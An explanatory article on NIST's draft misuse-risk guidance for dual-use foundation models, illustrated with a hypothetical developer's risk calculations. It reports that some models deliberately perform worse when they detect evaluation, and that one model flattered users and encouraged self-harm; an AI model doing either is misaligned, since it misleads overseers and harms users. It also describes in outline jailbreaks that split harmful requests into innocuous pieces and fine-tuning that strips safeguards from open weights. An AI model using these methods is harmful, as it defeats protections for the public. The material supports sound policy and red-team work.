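# NIST's draft guidance on managing misuse risk from dual-use foundation models (NIST AI 800-1)

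## What the guidance was for, and why released weights are a special case

The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1, 2024) is voluntary draft guidance for organizations that build large AI models. Misuse risk covers both the likelihood and the size of the harm that people could cause by deliberately misusing a model, such as by getting its help to make a biological weapon or by generating sexual images of a real person without consent. The institute, then a new part of the US government, proposed ways for developers to anticipate these uses before training a model, measure how much the model would help with them, and reduce the danger before and after release. It published a first draft in July 2024 and a second in January 2025.

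Much of the argument about the guidance concerns a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers, while others let anyone download them. Much of the usual advice about preventing misuse assumes that the developer has kept the weights private.

### Guidance from an agency that does not regulate

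The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is an agency of the US Commerce Department that develops measurement methods, technical standards and guidance. It was founded in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards. NIST does not regulate industries or enforce standards on them, according to *NIST*, an introduction from IEEE, the engineers' professional association.

NIST's AI guidance is voluntary in the same sense as its Cybersecurity Framework, the 2014 guidance on managing computer-security risk. NIST's *Cybersecurity Framework FAQS Framework Basics* says that organizations don't have to use the framework, and advises those that do to adapt it to their own threats and risk tolerance instead of treating it as a checklist. In the AI guidance, NIST likewise presents its practices as suggestions and accepts that a developer may reach the same objective another way.

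NIST guidance is voluntary, but a company that ignores it may later have to explain why. The law firm Morrison Foerster pointed out in *NIST Releases Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023) that NIST publications often become standard industry practice, and that buyers doing due diligence and regulators making inquiries may judge companies against them. Its example was the Federal Trade Commission, which wrote in 2016 that the core functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework matched lapses it had alleged in its enforcement cases.

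NIST usually publishes a draft, invites public comments, revises the text and issues a final version. Public participation can be extensive, with more than 3,000 people joining workshops and webinars on the Cybersecurity Framework. On July 26, 2024, according to NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces New Guidance, Tools*, the agency issued final versions of three other AI documents that it had released as drafts on April 29. The same day it released the first draft of NIST AI 800-1, with comments due by September 9. It followed this with a second draft, rather than a final version, on January 15, 2025, and took comments until March 15 (NIST, 2025).

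### The order that asked for it

President Biden set the July deadline in Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which he signed on October 30, 2023. Section 4.1(a)(ii) gave the Secretary of Commerce, acting through NIST's director, 270 days to establish guidelines that would enable developers to red-team their models, which means having people attack a system as an adversary would to find its flaws. These were to include guidelines on how to assess dual-use foundation models for safety, security and trustworthiness, and how to act on the results. Biden exempted AI that forms part of a national security system.

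Two days after the signing, the Commerce Department announced the U.S. AI Safety Institute (AISI), the body within NIST that would write the guidance (*Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, 2023). AISI was to lead the government's work on AI safety, particularly the evaluation of the most advanced models. It was also to help develop standards for testing models, provide test environments for researchers and work with similar institutes abroad, starting with Britain's. AISI became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025.

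Section 4.2 of the order required companies developing these models to report to the government on their training plans, on how they protected their weights, and on how the models performed in red-team tests "based on guidance developed by NIST". Until that guidance existed, companies had to describe any tests they had already run on a short list of dangers, including biological weapons and software vulnerabilities. So although no developer had to follow the guidance, it could have set the terms of a report that some developers had to file. That possibility ended when President Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*). AISI had also cited a statute, the National AI Initiative Act, as a basis for the guidance.

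### What counts as a dual-use foundation model

The first draft took its scope from the order's definition, which has several conditions, all of which a model must meet.

The model must be "trained on broad data" and generally use self-supervision, which means it learns by predicting parts of its data from other parts, without human-labeled examples. It must also be "applicable across a wide range of contexts". Together, these conditions cover general-purpose systems such as large language models and exclude tools built for one job.

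The model must contain "at least tens of billions of parameters". Parameters here are, in effect, the weights, so this sets a minimum size. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), another Commerce agency, puts the minimum at ten billion. NTIA was uneasy about it because many capable open-weight models were smaller, and better training methods kept lowering the size needed for a given level of performance. The minimum also fits poorly with the harms AISI meant to address, which included child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate imagery. NTIA noted that people were producing both with models well under ten billion parameters. AISI acknowledged in an endnote that smaller image models can do harm too.

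Next comes danger. A model qualifies if it "exhibits, or could be easily modified to exhibit," high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety. Biden gave three examples:

- making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically;
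- evading human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation.

The words "such as by" introduce the list, so other serious risks can count as well.

The phrase "could be easily modified to exhibit" makes the test depend on what somebody else could turn the model into, as well as on what it does when it leaves the developer. Suppose a company trains a model on a great deal of biology and then teaches it to refuse questions about pathogens. If a competent outsider could easily undo the refusals by fine-tuning (further training on new data), the model still qualifies. The order gives no measure of "easily", such as a budget or a level of skill. Under the definition's closing sentence, models qualify even if the developer supplies them with technical safeguards meant to block the unsafe capabilities.

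The same definition covers open-weight models and hosted ones, which users reach only through the servers of the developer or a partner. But the method of release affects what the developer can do about misuse afterwards.

### Hosted and open-weight models

Imagine that someone is using a model to write convincing fraudulent emails, and that the developer would like to stop it.

| | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
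|---|---|---|
| Who can see the requests? | The developer or its hosting partner | Whoever runs the copy; by default the developer sees nothing |
| Who can suspend the user? | The developer or partner, by closing the account | Nobody, if the user runs the model on their own hardware |
| Who can patch a safeguard? | The developer, for all users at once | The developer can publish a better version, but old copies still work and users can strip safeguards out |
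| Who can withdraw the model? | The developer, by switching off access | Nobody; the developer and download sites can only stop further downloads from those sites |

The last row is the hardest to get around. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) write in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that "open release of model weights is irreversible." Users can share copies with one another even if the developer objects. The French company Mistral AI released its model Mixtral 8x7b over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central point of control.

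The contrast is a little less stark in practice. Many people run open-weight models on rented machines, and some hosting companies know which models their customers are using, so a developer can ask those companies to watch for abuse. Very large models need data-center hardware, so there are fewer places to run them unnoticed. Developers also have imperfect control over hosted models. Users can "jailbreak" them with carefully worded prompts, and where a developer sells fine-tuning as a service, customers can use it to weaken the safeguards. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a closed release is safe merely because it is closed. Still, a developer who discovers a jailbreak in a hosted model can respond the same day.

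The public benefits when developers give up this control. Researchers need weights for several kinds of studies of how models work and fail. They also need models to remain available, since nobody can repeat an experiment on a hosted model that its owner has retired. A hospital or a bank can run an open-weight model on its own machines without sending confidential records to an AI company. Smaller firms can build on a model they could not have afforded to train. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that the computing time for Meta's Llama 2 models would have cost around $6 million at early-2024 prices, and anyone could download the models. People who run a model locally, and not only the company that made it, can also decide what behavior is acceptable.

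These benefits have limits. Some research needs the training data as well as the weights, and developers often don't release the data. More competition among companies that build on models does little to reduce concentration in the chip market. Cheap customization helps small firms adapt a model to a neglected language, but it also helps criminals remove the model's safeguards.

### Marginal risk

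The marginal risk of releasing a model is the risk it adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible. For example, a language model that recites facts about a virus adds little or no marginal risk if those facts are already on Wikipedia, even if the transcript looks alarming.

Bommasani, Kapoor and others had urged policymakers to think this way in an earlier brief, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarizes. The fuller argument came in February 2024 from Kapoor and colleagues, 25 authors in all, some of them at organizations with a stake in open models, such as Meta and Hugging Face. They proposed six steps for analyzing a misuse:

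1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Establish the risk that exists without open-weight models.
3. Establish the defenses that exist without them.
4. Present evidence of the risk that open-weight models add.
5. Ask how easily society could defend against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against this list and found six incomplete. They stressed that the gaps left those studies insufficient on their own to show added risk, but did not make them wrong.

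They also worked through two cases themselves. They judged the marginal risk low for automated discovery of software flaws, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the new ones too. They judged it considerable for non-consensual intimate imagery, because open image models ran on an ordinary laptop and had made it far easier for unskilled people to produce sexual pictures of a specific person. Both judgments apply to the models of early 2024. The first rested on the explicit but strong assumption that better models would not dramatically shift the balance between attack and defense.

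The idea's weakness is that the result depends on the choice of baseline. A new open-weight model may add a great deal of risk compared with a search engine and almost none compared with last month's open-weight model. If every developer measures only against the most recent release, each increase can look negligible while the total risk grows. NTIA used the concept but cautioned that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another one. Kapoor and colleagues note that their framework also cannot weigh risks against benefits or account for dangers nobody has thought of.

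### NTIA's recommendation on open weights

Biden had separately ordered a report on whether the government should restrict open weights. NTIA (2024) received 332 public comments and issued the report on July 30, four days after AISI's first draft appeared. The report recommended that the government not restrict the wide availability of weights "at this time", but monitor the risks and keep the option of restricting some classes of model later.

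NTIA held that risks could justify a restriction only if they were greater than those of comparable closed models, other technologies such as search engines, and open-weight models already in circulation. It found too little evidence either to conclude that restrictions were warranted or to rule them out for good. It judged that no model of the time, open or closed, gave more help with weapons than information already on the internet. It added that information might not be the main obstacle, since a would-be attacker still has to produce the agent in a laboratory.

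Restricting the release of weights would hamper outside scrutiny and safety research, and might push investment and talent to more permissive countries. If other countries kept releasing weights, the danger would persist despite US restrictions. A ban would also remove much of the evidence needed to judge whether it was sensible. NTIA did not favor a hands-off policy either, because it would have made it harder for officials to spot risks as they developed. The drawback of monitoring was that the government did not yet have the capacity to do it well.

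NTIA itself raised the weakest point in this position. Most research examines models that are already public, so researchers might not find proof that a model's weights are dangerous until after their release, when nobody can take them back. The agency's partial remedy was to watch the leading closed models, because it expected open-weight models to match them within months or years. That could give officials some warning, but it would not settle whether a developer should publish a finished model's weights, a decision NTIA's recommendation left to the developer.

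## July 2024: what the first draft asked of developers

The U.S. AI Safety Institute released the first draft in late July 2024, and a formal call for comments followed on August 8. NIST's *Request for Comments on the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's Draft Document* (2024) contained five optional questions. NIST asked what practical obstacles developers would face, how the advice should vary with model type and release method, and how to give proper weight to real-world monitoring. It also asked how developers could document their work without exposing trade secrets, and how they could cooperate with business partners. NIST did not accept confidential submissions, so companies had to describe any difficulties publicly.

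AISI wrote the draft for the company that first trains a model. That company has the most influence over what the model can do, what safeguards it has and who can use it. A cloud provider that runs the model on the developer's behalf takes on some of the same responsibilities. AISI encouraged auditors, government agencies and firms that build products on the model to share information, but it did not focus on them.

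The harms in scope included chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate imagery of real people. Some of these were already happening, while others, such as a novel biological weapon made with a model's help, had not yet happened but were possible. AISI left out bias, discrimination, false statements that a model makes by mistake, and accidents, and referred developers to other guidance for some of these. The draft still covered more than most companies' own safety frameworks do. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, found that most of these frameworks concentrate on weapons, hacking and models that act autonomously. Only a minority cover child sexual exploitation, and intimate imagery gets less emphasis.

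### The four layers

AISI divided its advice into objectives, practices, recommendations and documentation. An objective is an outcome to aim for, such as managing the risk that someone steals the model. A practice is a way to achieve it, such as assessing who might try to steal the model. A recommendation is a detail that often makes the practice effective, such as considering whether an employee might help an outsider. Documentation is a record that lets others check whether the developer followed the practice, such as a summary of the evidence about theft.

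A developer could publish these records or share them only with selected parties. If it replaced a practice with one of its own, AISI wanted an equally detailed record and an explanation of why the alternative worked at least as well. AISI cautioned that following every practice would not guarantee that nobody misused the model. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned clients in *NIST Issues AI Risk-Management Guidance* that departing from the recommendations could create insurance or liability risks.

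The draft lists seven objectives and 21 practices, roughly in order from the first plans for a model to its use by the public. AISI expected developers to repeat steps.

A hypothetical company, Halden, can illustrate all of them. Halden is planning a large language model that will be very good at programming, and customers will reach the model only through Halden's servers. Halden worries about a single kind of misuse, although a real developer would have a longer list. All of Halden's numbers are invented, and AISI gave no formula for combining such numbers.

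### Objective 1: anticipate misuse

Under practice 1.1, the developer should keep a list of threat profiles. Each one names an actor, a malicious task and the "capability of concern", the model ability that would make the task possible. The developer should consider well-known dangers. It should also think about consulting outside experts, and perhaps letting them experiment freely with a model, since they may find a misuse that its own staff missed. It should record the list, its reasons for thinking the list adequate, and who helped write it.

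Halden's profile describes ransomware gangs that can run other people's hacking tools but cannot write their own. Their task is to find an unknown flaw in the remote-access software that hospitals use and write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of the flaw. The capability of concern is finding and exploiting software flaws automatically.

Next, in practice 1.2, the developer assesses how much harm would follow if the actor succeeded. AISI wanted an estimate of how far the model would increase the scale of the activity, cut its cost or make it more effective, compared with other tools available to the same actor. Kapoor and colleagues had argued for assessing this marginal risk, and AISI cited their paper here. The developer also estimates how many people might try, or how often. It then considers defenses outside the model, because a model that helps plan an attack adds little risk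 if an outside control would stop the attack however easy the planning became. The developer records the results in an impact assessment for each profile.

Halden counts 20 gangs that want to attack hospitals this way but can't with their current tools. It guesses that a gang with a working exploit would have a 2% chance, over a year, of carrying out an attack that costs more than $100 million. The 2% estimate already allows for hospitals that keep good backups and software makers that fix flaws quickly.

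Under Practice 1.3, the developer estimates a planned model's dangerous capabilities before training starts. It finds similar models whose dangerous capabilities have already been measured and compares their characteristics with those of the planned model. It should also say how uncertain the estimate is, given how different the models are and how good the earlier tests were. If the estimate is uncertain and includes the possibility of significant risk, AISI suggested relying on it less, for example by testing the model periodically during development. The developer keeps both the early estimate and the later measurements. A reader could compare them to see how well the company forecasts, which matters for its next model.

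Halden's previous model wrote a working exploit in 15% of trials. Halden forecasts 60% for the new one but thinks anything from 30% to 80% is plausible. Because that range is so wide, Halden plans to test partly trained versions during training.

### Objective 2: decide how much risk is too much

Under Practice 2.1, the developer identifies the level of misuse risk it considers unacceptable for each threat profile. It considers how much the model would cut the cost of the malicious task, how many more people could carry it out, and how much more damage each could do. It also weighs the model's benefits and any legal obligations.

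AISI did not supply a threshold, a unit of measurement or a method for weighing benefits against harm. The developer sets its own limit, which nobody outside has to approve, and can change it later. AISI recommended refining thresholds continuously, for example when the developer expects greater benefits from the model. A company that stands to make a lot of money from a model will usually find it easy to raise its estimate of those benefits.

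In other dangerous industries, regulators set limits on risk. AISI's source for this practice, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), gives examples. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per hour of flight. British nuclear regulators call a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable if it is above one in 10,000 per plant per year. Koessler and colleagues think regulators are ultimately the most legitimate people to set such limits for AI too. They nonetheless encouraged companies to start experimenting, partly because a limit fixed in advance makes it harder for a company to look at a bad result and decide it is fine after all. However, such a limit also gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate in the first place.

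Companies have published many frameworks since then, but Bengio and colleagues found in 2026 that these typically contain no explicit quantitative limits on risk. They also found no established way to validate, before release, a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable.

Halden first decides how much risk to accept. It sets a limit that the new model must not add more than 2 percentage points to the yearly chance of a hospital attack costing over $100 million. A limit of 5 points would also have followed practice 2.1.

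Under Practice 2.2, the developer writes a roadmap that sets out what security and safeguards it will need, when it expects to have them, and how it will change its plans if the danger grows faster than the protections. The last part is the most useful, because a release schedule can otherwise become very hard to change. Halden's roadmap includes three months for outside testing and a smaller launch if the tests go badly.

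### Objective 3: prevent theft of the model

Halden's customers will never see the model's weights, but a thief who copied the weights could run the model without Halden's filters or monitoring. AISI therefore put theft ahead of testing and release. The draft said developers should train a model whose safety depends on secrecy only after they have sufficiently reduced the risk of theft.

Under practice 3.1, the developer assesses who might try to steal the model and what skills and resources they would have. The developer should account for insiders as well as hackers, check how well its own security follows standard cybersecurity advice, and consider hiring people to attempt a break-in. It records a summary of the evidence, including the results of any such tests.

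In Practice 3.2, AISI recommended that before training a model with greater capabilities of concern, a developer combine its forecast of those capabilities with its estimate of the chance of theft and compare the result with its own risk threshold. If the risk is too high, the developer should "adjust or halt further development" until the risk is under control. It should repeat the comparison periodically and before any later step that could make the model significantly more dangerous, and keep a record of each assessment.

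At the second decision point, Halden must decide whether to start training. It assumes that a stolen copy would reach all 20 gangs, and that each would have a 60% chance of getting a working exploit from it. With a 2% chance of disaster per exploit, theft would add about 21 percentage points to the yearly chance of a major attack. Halden puts the chance of theft at 10% a year, so theft alone adds about 2.1 points of risk. Halden delays training because this exceeds the limit of 2 points even before it serves any customers.

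Under practice 3.3, the developer keeps its security strong enough to prevent theft and strengthens it as the risk grows. AISI mentioned limiting which employees can access the weights, protecting against the transfer of very large files out of the company, and protecting against extraction attacks, in which someone reconstructs part of a model by sending it many queries. The developer documents these measures in a summary. If it found the risk unacceptable the first time, it should then assess the risk again. Halden spends several months on security, lowers its estimate of the chance of theft to 2%, and starts training after calculating a risk from theft of about 0.4 points.

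A company that waits while its rivals go ahead may lose a lot, and at least one leading developer has backed away from promising to wait. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the version that Anthropic (2026) released on February 24, 2026 dropped this pledge, and one executive explained that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead." Any developer following practice 3.2 would face the same pressure. However, Bengio and colleagues list OpenAI and Meta among the companies whose frameworks still provided for stopping development at the highest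 level of risk.

### Objective 4: measure the risk

Once there is a model to test, the developer measures its dangerous capabilities (practice 4.1) and has people try to get past its safeguards (practice 4.2). Both tests are needed because a model might be able to write an exploit but refuse when asked, and the developer needs to know how far it can rely on that refusal.

The most direct test of a capability is often expensive, dangerous or illegal, so AISI described substitutes that developers could use for practice 4.1. The developer can compare the new model with a proxy model, a similar one whose risks are known. If the two perform alike across a wide range of tests, the older model's results may be good enough for the new one. The developer can also use proxy tasks, which are safer than the real task but similar enough to support a conclusion. A third option is to begin with cheap automated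 tests that are easier than the real task. A model that fails them probably can't do the real task, so the developer can stop there. A pass is weaker evidence, because many models may be able to do only the easy version. If the model passes or the results are unclear, AISI wanted the developer to go on to the more expensive test.

AISI warned that a model's real capability may exceed what a proxy test measures. Attackers will connect the model to other software and work hard to get the best out of it, so testers should do the same. If testers put in less effort than an attacker would, they should say how much uncertainty remains. Developers should also avoid testing a model on material from its training data, because it may have memorized the answers.

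The draft asked developers to record which tests they used for each threat profile, include a sample of the data, and describe their methods in enough detail for someone else to repeat them. It also asked them to explain how the test tasks relate to the real danger and, if they relied on a proxy model, to name it and describe the differences that might matter.

Halden's third decision is whether cheap tests are enough. It gives the model small practice programs with known flaws, and the model breaks into nearly all of them. So Halden builds an imitation hospital network, isolated from the internet, and runs the long test. The model writes a working exploit in 60% of trials, as Halden had forecast.

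The purpose of red-teaming in practice 4.2 is to support a particular claim, that a given kind of attacker is unlikely to succeed in misusing the model. To make that claim, AISI said, the developer should first check that a well-resourced red team can't do it either, under realistic conditions. A team could easily fail for the wrong reasons, so most of the nine recommendations concern how to make its failure mean something:

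- The developer sets the goal in advance, chooses people able to achieve it, and gives them an incentive to succeed.
- The testers come from outside the company and have no interest in a reassuring result.
- They know at least as much about the system as an attacker would.
- If they have less time or skill than the attacker, the developer takes that into account, and may make their task easier to compensate.
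- The developer considers legal protection for them, such as a waiver of its terms of service.

The developer also considers each level of access an attacker might have, from ordinary use to possession of the weights, and finds the lowest level at which the team succeeds. It then states how long the results should hold, because attackers could use a new jailbreak published after the test. The record covers the team's goal, its members' expertise, its resources and timetable, the strategies it tried, and what it achieved at each level of access.

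Halden hires five security specialists for six weeks. They find that the model refuses to write an exploit but will help with one if they split the work into small requests that look harmless. After comparing the specialists with the gangs, Halden estimates that each gang would have a 10% chance of getting a working exploit this way.

### Objective 5: deploy only when the risk is within tolerance

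For practice 5.1, the developer works out how each possible release would change the misuse risk, considering how many people would get access and to what. AISI singled out selling fine-tuning as a service and publishing the weights as choices that limit what a developer can do about misuse later. The developer records the level of access, the risks and the safeguards it expects to use for each possible release.

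Practice 5.2 is to put in place safeguards proportionate to the risk. AISI listed examples in an appendix. Developers can remove dangerous material, such as biological sequence data, from the training data. They can train the model to refuse harmful requests, or add separate software that detects and blocks them. They can give a small group of users access first and expand gradually. If a model is very dangerous, they can keep it inside the company, log what employees do with it, and require several of them to be present when anyone uses it. If nothing else is sufficient, they may have to change their plans substantially or not develop the model.

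AISI wanted developers to have reliable evidence that a safeguard works before depending on it. It said they should consider repeating the red-team exercise if they added safeguards after a bad test result. It also asked them to record their safeguards and summarize how they performed in testing.

The earlier practices lead up to practice 5.3, under which the developer should go ahead with a release only if it has adequately managed the risk. At a minimum, the risk should be within the developer's own tolerance. Otherwise the developer should modify, delay or cancel the release. AISI also suggested leaving a margin of safety between the estimated risk and that tolerance, because attackers keep learning after a model is released. The margin should be larger when the harm is more severe or the estimate less certain, but AISI didn't say how large. The developer should also record why it concluded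 that it could go ahead.

Halden's fourth decision point is whether to release the model. It assumes 20 gangs, each with a 10% chance of getting past the safeguards and then a 2% chance of causing a disaster, so ordinary use would add about 3.9 points of risk. Theft adds 0.4, for a total of 4.3, more than twice the limit, so Halden delays the release. It drops its plan to sell fine-tuning, checks the identity of customers who want help with security work, and builds a filter that looks for an attack spread over many small requests. After the red team tries again, Halden lowers its estimate of each gang's chance of getting past the safeguards from 10% to 3%. The total is now about 1.6 points, 0.4 below the limit, and Halden releases the model.

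Numbers like these are probably not reliable enough to decide whether a model is released. Koessler and colleagues recommended that risk estimates inform that decision but not determine it, at least until the estimates become more reliable. They preferred that companies use risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds, which are limits on what a model can do in tests, and then rely on the capability thresholds. For example, Halden might say that it will add stronger protections to any model that writes a working exploit in over 20% of trials. It can measure that rate much more easily than the yearly chance of a hospital attack.

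AISI left some room for judgment, since a developer may refuse a release that falls within its threshold. But meeting the threshold is the minimum condition for release, so a developer that underestimates the risk can wrongly conclude that a model meets it.

### Objective 6: watch for misuse and respond

Developers learn things after release that testing could not show, so in practice 6.1 AISI recommended that they monitor their distribution channels, such as their websites and APIs, for misuse where possible. It recommended automated detection, with people reviewing flagged cases, partly to protect the privacy of users whose activity is not flagged. Developers should keep testing the detector, because a month with few detections may only mean that attackers have learned to avoid it. They should also ask other companies that distribute the model to monitor their own channels and report back.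 They should document how they monitor each channel and how they know the monitoring works. AISI made separate suggestions for developers who release model weights.

Under Practice 6.2, developers should have a process for responding to misuse. They should decide in advance who is responsible, plan for scenarios they have not yet seen, and consider holding drills. They should also document the process in a summary that includes each person's role.

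Four months after the release, Halden's filter picks out a group of accounts that are using a new jailbreak to target hospital software. At this fifth decision point, Halden closes the accounts and recalculates the risk. The jailbreak has made the gangs much more likely to succeed, and the total risk is over the limit again. Halden switches off the model's security features for all customers until it has a fix, which it can do because nobody else has a copy of the model.

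Under practice 6.3, developers should protect and reward staff who report problems related to misuse, and set up a formal process for resolving their concerns quickly. They should also keep a summary of this policy.

Practice 6.4 extends protection to outside researchers. Showing that a model's safeguards are weak usually requires breaking them, which may violate the terms of service, and the developer could then close the researcher's account or sue. AISI therefore recommended a safe harbor, a public promise not to take these steps against researchers who act in good faith and follow the developer's disclosure policy. That policy explains how to report a flaw to the developer, how to share it with the public, and how the developer will respond. AISI also suggested that developers consider giving vetted researchers a version of the model with fewer safeguards. The draft asks the developer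 to document both its promise and how it grants this access.

The safe harbor gives the developer much discretion, because the developer writes the disclosure policy and will presumably be the first to judge whether a researcher acted in good faith. It would still be an improvement for researchers who otherwise have no promise of protection.

Under practice 6.5, the developer pays people who find flaws and report them under the disclosure policy. Software companies have long paid such bounties, and Bengio and colleagues note that several AI developers now do too. The record consists of the terms of the bounty and instructions for submitting a flaw. In Halden's case, a student who found the new jailbreak first might have sold it, posted it or kept quiet. A safe harbor and a bounty give the student a good reason to tell Halden.

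### Objective 7: tell others

Under practice 7.1, the developer publishes regular reports, for example with each major version of a model. AISI wanted the reports to include the methods and results of pre-release tests, the safeguards, relevant facts about the training data, and how the developer decides whether to release a model. They should also cover what businesses that build on the model need to do about misuse. The developer can leave out details that would endanger the public or help someone defeat a safeguard. This is the only practice for which AISI listed no documentation, presumably because the report itself serves that purpose.

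Under Practice 7.2, the developer also regularly shares information about how it manages risk, in at least as much detail as in the documentation listed for the other practices. The recipients must be independent of the people who build and release the model, and must be able to hold the company to account, for example by publicizing its failings. This is the closest the draft comes to an outside check on a company that sets its own thresholds. An independent reader of Halden's file could ask where the figure of 20 gangs came from, or why the limit was 2 points. But the developer chooses the readers, and AISI asked only for a summary of who they are and what they receive.

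Practice 7.3 covers incident reporting. The developer defines which kinds of misuse it will report, collects verified cases in a common machine-readable format, and sends them to third parties such as public databases of AI incidents. It also documents the process, with an example of something it would report and to whom. If Halden reports that gangs are splitting attacks into small requests, its competitors can look for the same pattern in their own logs, and Halden can leave the wording of the jailbreak out of the report.

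Some of this has since become law. Bengio and colleagues cite California's SB 53, which sets requirements for incident reporting and transparency about safety frameworks.

### The difficulties AISI admitted

Several inputs to Halden's calculation are close to guesses, so it is less precise than it looks. AISI acknowledged the general problem before setting out any objectives, listing seven difficulties in identifying and measuring misuse risk. Each difficulty weakens some of the practices more than others.

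| What is difficult | Practices it weakens most |
|---|---|
| People can use a foundation model in many fields, including ones the developer never considered | The list of threat profiles (1.1) and monitoring (6.1) |
| Performance on one task may say little about performance on another, even a related one | Proxy models, proxy tasks and cheap tests (4.1) |
| More data, computing power or parameters often improve a model, but nobody can say precisely by how much | Forecasts (1.3), and the decision to train or wait (3.2) |
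| A measured capability does not translate clearly into a likelihood or amount of harm | Impact assessments (1.2), thresholds (2.1) and release decisions (5.3) |
| Methods for testing safeguards under real conditions are immature | Red-teaming (4.2) and the choice of safeguards (5.2) |
| Few people have the necessary expertise, and others may closely guard information about weapons | Threat profiles (1.1), impact assessments (1.2) and red-teaming (4.2) |
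| Testers cannot easily imitate real attackers, who may have more time, equipment or specialist knowledge | Estimates of theft (3.1), capability tests (4.1) and red-teaming (4.2) |

The gap between capability and harm is probably the most serious, because the whole scheme depends on comparing a risk with a threshold. Halden can measure how often its model writes an exploit, but it can't measure in a laboratory how often an exploit leads to a disaster, because that depends on the gangs, the hospitals and the police. If the true figure is 5% rather than 2%, the risk at release was about 3.9 points, nearly double the limit, even though Halden released the model in good faith. Koessler and colleagues add that there are few past incidents to learn from, and that the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which have the intelligence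 on who might attack and how.

Developers can also overestimate misuse risk. AISI gave the example of cheap tests that suggest a danger more realistic tests fail to confirm. Like NTIA, it pointed out that an attacker's main obstacle may be something other than information. A developer that ignored this could hold back a useful model unnecessarily.

Testing safeguards is still hard. According to Bengio and colleagues, attacks on safeguards succeed less often than they used to, but still relatively often. Researchers have got past some models' safety training just by putting a harmful request in the past tense. Red-team results can change significantly depending on who the testers are, what instructions they get, how many attempts they make and which tools the model can use. Halden's estimate of 3% came from five people who had already attacked the same system once, and five other people might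 well have produced a different estimate.

AISI's list concerned the limits of the people doing the testing, but developers now also have to worry about how the model behaves when tested. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, and that in experiments some have performed worse under evaluation than elsewhere. AISI's advice to put as much effort into a test as an attacker would helps somewhat, but a developer could follow it and still record a low score for a model that would perform better for a criminal.

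## July 2024: how the first draft treated developers who release weights

Halden could switch off its model's security features because nobody else had a copy, an option that developers give up when they publish their weights. The U.S. AI Safety Institute spread its advice to such developers across the objectives, an appendix and the endnotes of the first draft, often in a single sentence, and did not give them a separate chapter.

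### The passages on weights

AISI addressed the release of weights most directly in Recommendation 5.1.2. It asked developers to identify how much access a malicious person could get from each possible release, and warned that "sharing the model's weights can significantly limit options to monitor for misuse" and to respond to it.

Recommendation 6.1.6 covers monitoring for misuse when malicious users can run the model on their own. AISI advises the developer to "consider mechanisms other than" watching its own channels, building automated detectors, or checking that the detectors work, but doesn't name any alternatives. Recommendation 6.1.4 still applies, so the developer can ask other companies that distribute the model to look for misuse and report back.

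Under recommendation 6.2.3, a developer who can't reduce access to a model should plan how any misuse it discovers will inform later decisions about developing and releasing models. This may protect people from misuse of later models, but not of the one already released. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with two OpenAI models. OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, in April 2025, then returned to the earlier version after outside testers found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model downloaded over 3 million times a month from the hosting platform Hugging Face.

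Two testing recommendations apply to every developer but matter most to those who publish weights. Under 4.1.6, testers should reasonably optimize a system for the task and use it to assess what an attacker could achieve with the weights and other software. Under 4.2.8, the red team should consider every level of access, up to the code and parameters. AISI didn't mention fine-tuning in either recommendation, but anyone with the weights can fine-tune them, so a serious test would include it.

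In Appendix B, AISI listed control over the weights among its example safeguards. It told developers to consider when wide release is appropriate, because afterwards their options to withdraw the model or stop people from sharing and altering it are "severely limited." An endnote said developers should weigh any limit on access against the benefits of openness for innovation and research, including safety research.

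### Halden publishes its model

Suppose Halden publishes the weights of its finished model instead of selling access. The model still writes a working exploit in 60% of trials. But Halden can no longer use its estimate that each gang has a 3% chance of getting past the safeguards, because that figure depended on the identity checks and the filter, which ran on Halden's servers. The refusals are still part of the released model, but users can remove them by fine-tuning.

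The gangs in Halden's threat profile can run other people's tools but can't write their own. They don't need to do the fine-tuning themselves, though. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that a skilled team can strip out a model's safeguards and upload the result for ordinary users to download. One upload would be enough for all 20 gangs. Halden therefore has to consider both the attackers and anyone who might help them, even unknowingly.

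When Halden assessed the risk of theft, it calculated that the yearly chance of a major attack would rise by about 21 percentage points if all 20 gangs had the weights. The risk from theft was small only because Halden thought theft was unlikely. If Halden publishes the weights, the gangs will certainly be able to get them, so the full 21 points count against the limit of 2 points.

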